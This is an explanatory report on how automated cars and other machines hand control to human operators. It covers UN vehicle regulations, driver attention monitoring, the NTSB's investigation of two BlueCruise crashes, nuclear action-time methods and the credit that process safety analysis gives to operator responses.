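The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs type approval of Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. They may operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on the car's own screens. The car keeps driving itself, but within four seconds it must escalate the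 warning and add a vibration or tug. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, with deceleration that should normally not exceed 4 m/s².

The regulation partly avoids mistaking hands on the wheel for readiness. Taking hold of the wheel ends the takeover request only if the car also confirms that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or that their head is turned toward the driving task. But a driver who holds the wheel and brakes can take over without passing that check, and a driver who is looking at the road may still not have understood what is happening there.

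The ten seconds are a minimum wait before the fallback, and a hazard can still arise during them. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. At a constant 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must make the request more than half a kilometre ahead. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, it makes the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be late. The regulation requires "sufficient time" but doesn't specify how much a driver needs. The car must therefore still avoid collisions during the handover, including by braking for a blocked lane without the driver's help.

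The car must also check continuously that the driver can respond to a takeover request. It requests a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, which may last up to 15 seconds, before requesting a takeover. In the worst case, a driver who falls asleep just after passing the check goes unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleeps through a 15-second warning and at least ten seconds of requests. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres before it began to stop. This is tolerable only because the car can still drive itself during that time.

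Newer UN rules rely less on fixed numbers. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules depend more on the maker's safety management, its written case that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. Makers can therefore match the handover time to their systems, but weak evidence about drivers becomes more dangerous because there may be no fixed minimum. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA urged regulators on behalf of the world's motoring clubs not to underestimate what these systems demand of the people who supervise them.

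### China's requirement

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks, except for automated parking. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, describes the main provisions. A Level 3 system must monitor the driver's ability to take over. The standard also specifies when the system must start a minimal-risk strategy and how to carry it out. The system must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive driver.

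"Ability to take over" is a more demanding phrase than the "availability" in Regulation 157. A camera can show that a driver is awake and facing forward, but not whether the driver has ever handled a skid or understands the reason for a takeover request. How demanding the requirement is in practice will therefore depend largely on what evidence assessors accept. They will examine the manufacturer's processes and safety file, and an independent laboratory will run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. If the laboratory's drivers know that a request is coming, those tests will reveal little about how a surprised owner holding a phone would respond.

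### How nuclear regulators compare times

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant to justify the time for each manual action it relies on. NUREG-1852, its 2007 guidance on actions during a fire, compares the time available with the time required. The time available, which engineers calculate from the physics, is how long the plant can go without the action before exceeding a safety limit. The time required covers detecting the problem, diagnosing it, walking to the equipment, operating it and confirming that it worked. A randomly chosen crew demonstrates the action, and the plant adds a margin for what a drill can't reproduce, such as slower crews, smoke or a misplaced tool.

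Suppose a pump must be running within 40 minutes and the crew takes 18 minutes to start it in a drill. If slower crews might need 8 more minutes and smoke might add 6, the total is 32 minutes and the action is acceptable. If the crew also has to spend 10 minutes fetching a key from another building, the total rises to 42 minutes and the action is no longer acceptable. NRC guidance on manual backups for digital safety systems calls for closer review when the difference between the time available and the time needed is less than about 30 minutes.

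A nuclear crew is awake, trained, working as a team and following a written procedure. A driver is usually awake but has none of the other advantages, and yet gets a margin of only a few seconds, if any. The nuclear method would transfer well to cars and ships because it treats the machine and the person as separate questions, and an assessor can check the answer to each. It also counts the action as complete when the pump is running, not when someone has a hand on the switch.

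### A time budget for slow drivers

The calculation for a car gives a very different result for a slow driver than for an average one. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, takeover time averaged 3.6 seconds when people held a device. We assume that the standard deviation is half the average, or 1.8 seconds. The ratio was similar in the countdown study, where drivers averaged 19.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 9.3. We also assume that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that the manoeuvre after the first input takes four seconds.

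| Driver | Takeover time | With the manoeuvre | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.6 s | 7.6 s | 274 m |
| Slower than 95 in 100 | 7.0 s | 11.0 s | 397 m |
| Slower than 99 in 100 | 9.7 s | 13.7 s | 495 m |

A designer who allowed 7.6 seconds would give about 41% of drivers too little time. With ten seconds, more than 99% would at least have started to act, but if they also had to finish the manoeuvre in that time, about 9% would be too late. To cover 99% of drivers at 130 km/h, the car would have to detect the problem nearly half a kilometre away, which is beyond the reliable range of most car sensors. Maps and messages from other vehicles could give earlier notice of roadworks, but not of sudden hazards such as a ladder that has just fallen off a truck.

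The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, and it applies only to people who eventually respond. If one driver in 50 is asleep, at least 2% of drivers will miss any time budget of this kind. A standard should therefore specify the percentile, require tests on first takeovers by ordinary users, and count people who never respond as failures instead of dropping them from the data.

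### Skills that fade

Some operators respond in time but do the wrong thing because they are out of practice. In 1998, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill retention and found that average performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, so the typical person did worse than roughly 92% of the group had at the end of training. Performance declined more on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones.

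Pilots show the same difference. In 2014 Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even though many of them seldom practised it. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, planning the next steps and recognising instrument failures. Hand-flying can also decline without practice, since Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that pilots who had flown more by hand in recent weeks handled the aircraft better. Routine practice may not cover the conditions in which the automation shuts off. French investigators found that the pilots of Air France flight 447 had never trained in manual handling at high altitude.

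Rules on recent practice usually require a set number of events. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and can do so while the autopilot flies nearly all of each trip. Meeting this requirement doesn't exercise the skills that Casner's pilots had lost. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. This helps pilots practice handling the aircraft, but helps less with diagnosing problems.

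How often people must practise depends on the skill, and a trial can measure it. In 2019 Anderson and colleagues assigned hospital staff to brief training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who trained monthly performed excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% in the three-, six- and twelve-month groups. Training every three months was too infrequent for most people to reach that standard, although resuscitation is a short, fixed routine. An operator who must diagnose an unfamiliar fault could plausibly need at least as much practice.

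A practice requirement should name the failures to rehearse, include diagnosis as well as manual work, and base the interval between sessions on how long performance stays acceptable. Employers can arrange this for ship's engineers and control-room staff, but private drivers have no employer to train them, and every commute in automated mode reduces their ordinary practice. Manufacturers could ask owners to rehearse takeovers in light traffic, but a planned rehearsal only partly prepares someone for a sudden request. The one-second improvement in Zhang's data came from repetition within the same experiment, so it might not last until the next real request.

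### When the machine must act by itself

A manual response is acceptable as the main safeguard only if the time available exceeds the time a slow operator needs, plus a margin. Otherwise, the machine must reach a fallback state without help. In German nuclear plants, for example, automatic systems must as a rule be able to control an accident for the first 30 minutes, so that operators have time to work out what has happened before they have to act.

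More time doesn't help an operator who is asleep, ill or absent, so any machine that would become dangerous without a response needs a fallback. The designer has to subtract the time the fallback needs from the time available to the operator. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a blocked lane 250 metres ahead. It needs 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², which leaves 87 metres, or 2.4 seconds, before it must start braking. Few of the drivers in the example above would have done anything useful by then. The car can alert the driver, but safety assessors should assume that it will stop by itself.

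The fallback also has to be safe where it happens. Stopping in a live motorway lane may be reasonable in a slow traffic jam but deadly in fast traffic, so Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, takes over a light aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated, selects an airport and lands.

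A failure that disables the automation can also disable its fallback. Under Regulation 157, a car that has had a severe failure may no longer meet the requirements, and need only aim for a safe handover. The driver is then the last safeguard again, and is not guaranteed ten seconds to take over. The remedy is a second, independent means of braking and steering, or proof that such failures are rare enough to accept. Merat and Louw raise the opposite problem of whether a system that is working properly should hand control to an impaired driver who asks for it. If the fallback has already begun, a confused driver who grabs the wheel could make things worse.

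Designers can sometimes give the person more time by limiting what the machine does. At 60 km/h the same car needs 35 metres to stop, so a blocked lane 250 metres ahead leaves almost 13 seconds before it has to brake. In the example above, more than 99% of drivers would have responded by then. The original version of Regulation 157 allowed no more than 60 km/h.

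## Should the system check that the operator is attending?

A system that relies on a person should check that the person is attending. Such a check can detect that somebody pressed a button, touched a wheel or looked toward the road, but not whether they understood what they saw. It is still worth having, because even a driver with 13 seconds to respond has to be awake at the start of that time.

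### Pedals and buttons

Railways have used attention checks the longest. The simplest is the dead man's pedal, which stops the train if the driver releases it. In January 2003 the driver of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train left the track on a curve, and he and six passengers died.

A vigilance device requires repeated actions instead of steady pressure. Germany's version, Sifa, requires the driver to briefly release a pedal or button at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a light comes on, a sound follows 2.5 seconds later, and the emergency brake applies 2.5 seconds after that. A train at 160 km/h could travel about 1.6 km in those 35 seconds. American rules set the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the train's speed in miles per hour. That gives 40 seconds at 60 mph, and the train covers two-thirds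 of a mile between checks at any speed.

International rules allow ships much longer gaps between checks. They require a bridge watch alarm on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 150 gross tons or more. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2002 performance standard, the alarm stays quiet for 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting, and then shows a light on the bridge. If the officer doesn't press a reset button within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds it calls the master or a backup officer and, normally 90 seconds later, other crew. At the longest setting, a ship doing 15 knots can travel 5.8 km with a sleeping officer before anyone else hears an alarm. That delay may be acceptable in mid-ocean but is far too long near rocks.

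The alarm also has to be on. In March 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground in the Farne Islands, off north-east England, after the officer on watch fell asleep. British investigators found that nobody had switched on the watch alarm.

A 2002 review of vigilance devices for Britain's rail industry warned that even a working device can give false reassurance, because people learn to answer it without thinking. In sleep experiments that Ogilvie and Wilkinson reported in 1984, people kept pressing a button in response to faint tones during the lightest stage of sleep, though less reliably. A drowsy driver might also keep responding to a vigilance device.

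A British train warning has a similar weakness. A horn sounds in the cab at any signal that isn't green, and the driver presses a button to stop the brakes from applying. The horn and button are the same for caution and stop signals. In October 1999, a driver leaving London's Paddington station cancelled the warning at a red signal near Ladbroke Grove and drove into the path of an express, and 31 people died. The public inquiry put much of the blame on the signal's poor visibility and on driver training, so a habit of cancelling the warning explains at most part of the accident.

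### Hands on the wheel

Cars detect the driver's hands on the wheel with a torque sensor, which measures small turning forces, or a capacitive sensor, which detects touch. A torque sensor can't distinguish a hand from a weight attached to the wheel. In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered a company to stop selling a magnetic weight that silenced the hands-off warnings in Teslas.

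Drivers can also pass the sensor's check without paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, lent Teslas to 14 people for a month. Mueller and colleagues reported the results in 2025. The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with the automation on and received 3,858 attention warnings, which they usually ended within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. After the first week, warnings escalated 64% less often, but the drivers were increasingly likely to be looking away or doing something else in the seconds around each warning. The drop in escalations came from drivers learning how to respond to the warnings, not from better supervision.

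Eye tracking is a closer measure of attention. A camera, usually with infrared lamps so that it works in the dark, finds the driver's face and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. Software then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield or the centre screen. The designer must decide which zones count as attentive, how long the driver may look elsewhere, and how long a look at the road must last before the timer resets.

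### Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs type approval of Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, including European Union members but not the United States. The original text, which took effect in September 2024, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes.

At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after at most five seconds with hands off. It may wait up to five seconds longer while it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. If the driver still doesn't take the wheel, the car must add a sound or vibration within ten seconds of the first prompt.

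The sequence for a driver who looks away is faster.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begun its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a stop | 650 m |

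These are maximum times, and a carmaker may warn sooner or skip steps. In the worst case, the car travels 650 metres before it begins to stop, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. Eighteen seconds without supervision is more dangerous at Level 2 than at Level 3, because the car relies on the driver to notice whatever it misses.

The driver can also reset the warning timer with a very short look. UNECE requires the look to last long enough for the situation, but sets a minimum of only 200 milliseconds. If a maker applied only that minimum, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never receive a warning. The regulation therefore requires makers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road or issuing a warning at once. It doesn't specify a number of glances or a total time looking away, so the protection depends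 on what the maker proposes and the approval authority accepts. In May 2026 a UN working party was still considering changes to the paragraphs on visual disengagement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

If a driver gives no input for a long time, the car must also be able to assess whether they are still engaged, for example by checking for drowsiness. If the car has had to respond to an unavailable driver more than once, the system must stay off until the driver next starts the car. According to the regulation's introduction, current monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

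### Two crashes with BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es struck stationary vehicles at motorway speed while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was engaged. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what the attention checks recorded.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, possibly because its driver was drunk, with about four times the Texas legal limit of alcohol. A car ahead of the Ford changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the centre screen to a charging station, and told police he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

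Eight days later, in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of an Elantra had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a disabled Prius. Another car swerved around the two vehicles just before the Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing both men. The woman was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. She had probably been using her phone.

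Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range it might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake without cause. The owner's manual did not mention this. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, and both drivers had left it on. But it needed high confidence that the object ahead was a hazard, and Ford told investigators that it did not expect such systems to reach that level with a stationary car at night and at high speed. The driver was therefore the only effective safeguard against hitting a stopped car.

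BlueCruise used a camera on the steering column to check that the driver was watching the road. If the driver looked away from the windshield for five seconds, the car gave a warning on the instrument display, usually with a chime. If the driver was already looking at the display, the chime came three seconds later. More urgent sounds and a vibration followed, and eventually the car braked. But looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer.

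The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation for both drivers' failure to respond, and in Philadelphia it also blamed impairment. It criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and for letting them cruise at up to 20 mph above the speed limit even with the car's speed-limit assistant on. Regulation 171 already requires working emergency braking before the assistance can start, and it forbids a default setting above the detected speed limit.

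### The San Antonio glances under three rules

The San Antonio driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the screen. He looked at it three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance looked back at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The car classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. None of his glances at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for a single glance at a device, so a limit on individual glances would not have detected the problem either.

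Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European consumers, sets stricter conditions for its top safety ratings. Its tests require a warning when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

| Rule | Look at the road that resets the clock | Effect on his last five seconds |
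|---|---|---|
| Ford's 2022 system | 0.2 s | All three looks reset the timer, so no warning |
| Regulation 171, original text | Set by the maker, at least 0.2 s | No warning at the minimum, unless the maker's strategy for repeated glances gives one |
| Euro NCAP | 2 s | No look resets the clock, and 4 s count toward the limit of 10 |

It is unclear whether Euro NCAP's ten-second limit would have triggered a warning. Ford's system warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. By the second warning he had therefore looked away for at least 10 of the previous 30 seconds, which is Euro NCAP's limit. But if he looked at the road for two full seconds between the warnings, the count would have restarted and might not have reached ten before the impact. The car's data don't show whether he did.

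The NTSB puts the operator's time looking away at 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That figure seems too high, because it includes all of his long look away before the first warning, and most of that look fell outside the 30 seconds. The records establish only about 10 to 13 seconds, though the true total may be higher.

Eight seconds before the crash, the driver was about 270 metres from the Honda, far enough to stop, and the car was already warning him. An extra warning then would have added little. The system accepted a brief glance, and he went back to the screen. A rule requiring a longer look at the road addresses this failure better than one adding another chime.

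Even Euro NCAP's rule allows a lot of distraction. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for two would stay within both limits while looking away 59% of the time. The two-second looks at the road would at least give that driver a reasonable chance of seeing a stopped car.

### A phone in line with the road

The Philadelphia car warned its driver 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, its camera classified her with high confidence as looking at the road. But a picture the camera took two seconds before impact shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object with a straight lower edge.

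Investigators tested whether the camera could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the road. In November 2024 they put a man in the driver's seat of a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the picture, and asked him to look at several markers and at a phone held above the wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without the phone there, the system correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments.

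The camera on the steering column measured the direction of the operator's gaze, but it could not detect an object in his line of sight between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The gaze measurement could also be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windshield.

The test used one parked car and one man, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It shows that the system would have let her use a phone without warning her, but not that she was reading one when she crashed. Euro NCAP tests for this behaviour by requiring the car to detect a phone held near the upper left or right of the steering wheel. A designer could also place a second camera higher up, where it can see the driver's hands.

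In April 2026, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require every new car with Level 2 automation to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight, and to time its warnings so that drivers look away as little as possible. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, and requested replies within 90 days.

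### Looking at the hazard and still crashing

Some drivers crash even though they are looking at the hazard. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in all. The drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a large garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

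Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, despite explicit instructions about the car's limits. Many of the drivers had apparently expected the car to deal with the object, and realised too late that they had to act.

A bag on a test track is less frightening than a stopped car on a motorway, so 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on real roads. But the scenario closely resembles both BlueCruise crashes, in which the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stopped one. All 21 drivers would have passed both an eye-tracking check and a wheel-sensor check. An assessor therefore can't treat a high attention score as evidence that the driver will intervene, and needs a test in which the automation fails and the driver has to act.

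### Hands-free driving in the newer UN rules

The UN has meanwhile been relaxing the requirement to hold the wheel. The 01 amendments to Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2025, allow hands-free driving on motorways. They also let the car start some manoeuvres there, such as a lane change, while the driver holds the wheel. The 02 amendments let the car start manoeuvres during hands-free driving on motorways, and also on other roads, including city streets, if the driver is holding the wheel.

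GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists the 02 amendments among those adopted in June 2026. Governments have six months after notification to object, so the amendments could not have taken effect by early October. A separate proposal from April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would extend hands-free driving under the 01 amendments to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

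The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, opposed the 02 amendments after a UN working party endorsed them in January. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that drivers become less attentive as the car does more, yet remain legally responsible for everything it does. It objects that the main safeguard, checking where the driver is looking, doesn't show whether the driver is ready to act. Volvo's experiments support that objection.

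Some governments had doubts too. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier version before extending it, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that they added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. That did not answer the question, because the new uses rely on the same driver monitoring as the old ones. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring rules but worried that the changes brought Level 2 systems too close to fully automated driving.

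Carmakers have a reasonable case for eye tracking, because a hand resting on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, while a camera can detect a driver looking at a phone in their lap. General Motors has sold a hands-free system with such a camera in North America since 2017. In Europe, makers had to seek special approvals for hands-free systems, and common rules set minimum requirements for all of them. Makers also argue that the systems reduce the driver's workload, an aim that UNECE accepts in the regulation's introduction.

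In a 2024 study for IIHS, Jessica Cicchino found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what emergency braking and similar features already prevent. If the benefit is mainly comfort, regulators have good reason to ask for strong evidence before removing even a weak check, such as requiring a hand on the wheel.

ETSC also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. The 02 amendments require makers to report serious incidents to approval authorities. Governments had already voted 41 to 0 to add guidance on sharing incident information through a common database, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records. Neither step creates an independent investigator like the NTSB.

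### Ratings, mandates and a new specification

The European Union has required a distraction-warning system in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. It works during manual driving as well as with Level 2 automation. Above 50 km/h, it must warn a driver who has been looking down for about 3.5 seconds, and between 20 and 50 km/h, after about 6 seconds. The rule covers far more drivers than Regulation 171, but it requires the car only to warn the driver, not to stop.

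IIHS rates Level 2 systems on how well they keep drivers involved. Its tests cover eye and head tracking, a driver holding an object the size of a phone, and attempts to fool the wheel sensor with a weight. They also check how warnings escalate, whether the car slows if the driver doesn't respond, and whether the system works with seat belts undone or emergency braking off. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise, and none good.

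Ratings can change designs faster than laws can because manufacturers want good scores to advertise. But manufacturers can ignore ratings, and if a test uses a known set of phone positions, engineers may design the system to detect only those, so some positions should vary from one test to the next.

In 2025 ISO published ISO/TS 5283-1, a technical specification on driver readiness at Level 2. It gives carmakers and authorities a common reference for how a car should judge a driver's readiness and respond when the driver isn't ready. ISO issues technical specifications when a subject is still developing or experts have not yet agreed on a full standard. The United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. SAE never responded, and NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that it had enough expertise to write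 one alone.

### False warnings and switching off

Stricter limits catch more distraction but also produce more unnecessary warnings, because careful drivers look away too, to check a blind spot, for example. In the IIHS trial with Teslas, drivers received a warning about every three miles. At 65 mph that is about 20 an hour, which exceeds the process industry's target of 12 alarms an hour. In about half of the cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect, so people learn from those warnings to nudge the wheel rather than to watch the road.

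Drivers who find a warning annoying may switch it off. In 2018 Reagan and colleagues at IIHS reported on nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping warnings and assistance were on in only 51%. Lane warnings sound much more often than front crash warnings, which probably explains much of the difference. Attention warnings are also frequent, so drivers could switch them off too.

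Under the EU mandate, drivers may turn off distraction warnings, but the warnings come back on the next time they start the car. Someone who has to turn them off every morning may do so by habit, much as a train driver cancels a warning horn. A stronger rule for Level 2 automation is to make the assistance unavailable without the check. Regulation 171 does this by allowing the assistance to become active only if it can monitor the driver. A ship can't use the same rule because it has to keep sailing whether or not the watch alarm is on, so the master needs a key or password to control the alarm's settings, and the company has to check that the master uses the alarm.

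### What the car records

Investigators could reconstruct the two BlueCruise crashes only because Ford had chosen to record some of the data. US law doesn't require cars to have an event data recorder. If the maker fits one, it must store certain data, but these don't include whether Level 2 automation was on or where the driver was looking. A 2024 change extended the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds before a crash but added neither item.

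The records Ford kept had large gaps. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power as the cause, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived. In Philadelphia, the module saved two seconds of data from before the crash and a few very low-resolution pictures. One of Ford's programs for sending driving data to the company missed the last five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and the entire Philadelphia trip. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the camera's supplier to read the gaze data. Without that help, neither they nor the police could have told whether BlueCruise was on.

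Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterward, when NTSB contacted it. The board concluded that NHTSA's database of such crashes is probably incomplete, since makers can't report crashes they don't know about. It recommended that new Level 2 cars notify the maker of any reportable crash and record when the automation was available and engaged, what warnings it gave and which systems had faults. The board had made similar recommendations in 2017. NHTSA planned to consider recording requirements for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025.

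A more complete record would also be more intrusive. Drivers must agree to share data with Ford when they first activate BlueCruise, but can later opt out and keep the feature. The camera monitors the driver's face throughout, and an insurer, an employer or a divorce lawyer might want to see what it recorded. The EU is stricter about the distraction warning systems it requires. These systems may not record continuously, keep data longer than necessary or give third parties access, and they must delete the data immediately after processing.

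If Ford's camera had followed the EU rule, investigators would probably not have had the record of the San Antonio driver's glances or the picture of the object in the Philadelphia driver's hand. A car could protect privacy and still leave useful evidence by storing only the driver's gaze zone, without images, and overwriting each reading after a minute unless there is a crash. At Ford's rate of five readings a second, it would hold 300 readings. Investigators could have used them to check whether the San Antonio driver looked at the road for two full seconds between his warnings.

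## How much safety credit can occasional human intervention earn?

Safety credit for human intervention depends on how often the person will prevent the harm, and an attention check can show only that they were looking. In process plants, a trained operator who answers a well-designed alarm is usually credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A person who monitors only part of the time often gets less credit, or none.

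### From an action to a number

Process plants commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often an event that could start an accident will occur, then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it does not work when needed). When a safeguard is a human action, its safety credit is the reduction in risk the assessment attributes to it.

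Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years if nobody intervened, and the response to its high-level alarm fails one time in ten. The alarm response then reduces the expected frequency of overflows from 0.1 a year to 0.01 a year (0.1 × 0.1), or once in 100 years. Over a 30-year plant life, the chance of at least one overflow falls from about 95% to 26%. If the company tolerates only one overflow in 10,000 years, other safeguards must reduce the risk by another factor of 100.

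The result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the person, as this table for the same tank shows.

| Assumption | Probability of failure on demand | One overflow in |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 1 | 10 years |
| A person checks every half hour, and the hazard window is ten minutes | 0.76 | 13 years |
| A person notices, has time and acts correctly, each nine times in ten | 0.27 | 37 years |
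| The alarm equipment and the operator each fail one time in ten | 0.19 | 53 years |
| The equipment and operator together fail one time in ten | 0.1 | 100 years |

The half-hourly checks from the earlier example caught 24% of failures, so they earn very little safety credit here. For the whole response to fail only one time in ten, the operator must notice the failure, have time to respond and act correctly, each with a probability of about 97%.

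Analysts often take the probability that an operator will fail to respond correctly from a published source. After the Buncefield explosion, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that British fuel-storage sites had submitted to HSE. Most used a probability of 0.1, copied without evidence from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard on instrumented safety systems. Nine included a protection layer with a failure probability of 0.19, which results if the equipment and the operator each fail one time in ten.

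### When an alarm response counts

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (2026), by the consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello, sets out the four usual conditions an operator's response must meet to count as a protection layer. It draws on guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body.

- It is independent of the event that started the trouble and of every other layer.
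- The operator is able to do it, which includes being strong enough to close the valve and having enough time.
- The plant keeps the response in working order through written guides, training and practice for everyone who might be on shift, including stand-ins.
- Someone audits the records.

They accept a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, has clear instructions, gets feedback that the action is working, and doesn't need other people's help. If any of these conditions isn't met, the plant has to calculate the probability or measure it in drills.

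Bridges and colleagues start from a best-case error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by factors for practice and working conditions. An operator who practises the response once a year gets a factor of about 27, which gives 0.022. If that operator has worked more than 15 hours that day, another factor of 10 raises the rate to 0.22, which is above 0.1, so the response earns no credit. Missing or inaccurate procedures carry a factor of 20, which would raise 0.022 to 0.44. They describe procedures that are at most 75% accurate as normal in the process industry, so by their method many plants that claim 0.1 shouldn't. Their consultancy owns the method and set the factors partly from internal data, so the exact values deserve some scepticism.

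The time needed to detect the problem also counts toward the time limit. If operators would discover it only on rounds made every four hours, Bridges and colleagues count at least four hours for detection.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the limit of 0.1 to the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as a whole, so together they can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims more must treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, with the extra design and testing this requires. The guidance doesn't specify how reliable an operator is, and companies have differed widely on that. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some gave alarm responses no credit, while others allowed a factor of 100. For the tank above,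 this is the difference between an overflow every 10 years and one every 1,000.

HSE has been stricter than many companies. Chambers (2016) said in a talk, *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, that the regulator would reject credit in these studies for an operator who relies on the normal control system's sensor and alarm, uses a valve or pump that another layer also uses, or has other demands on their time.

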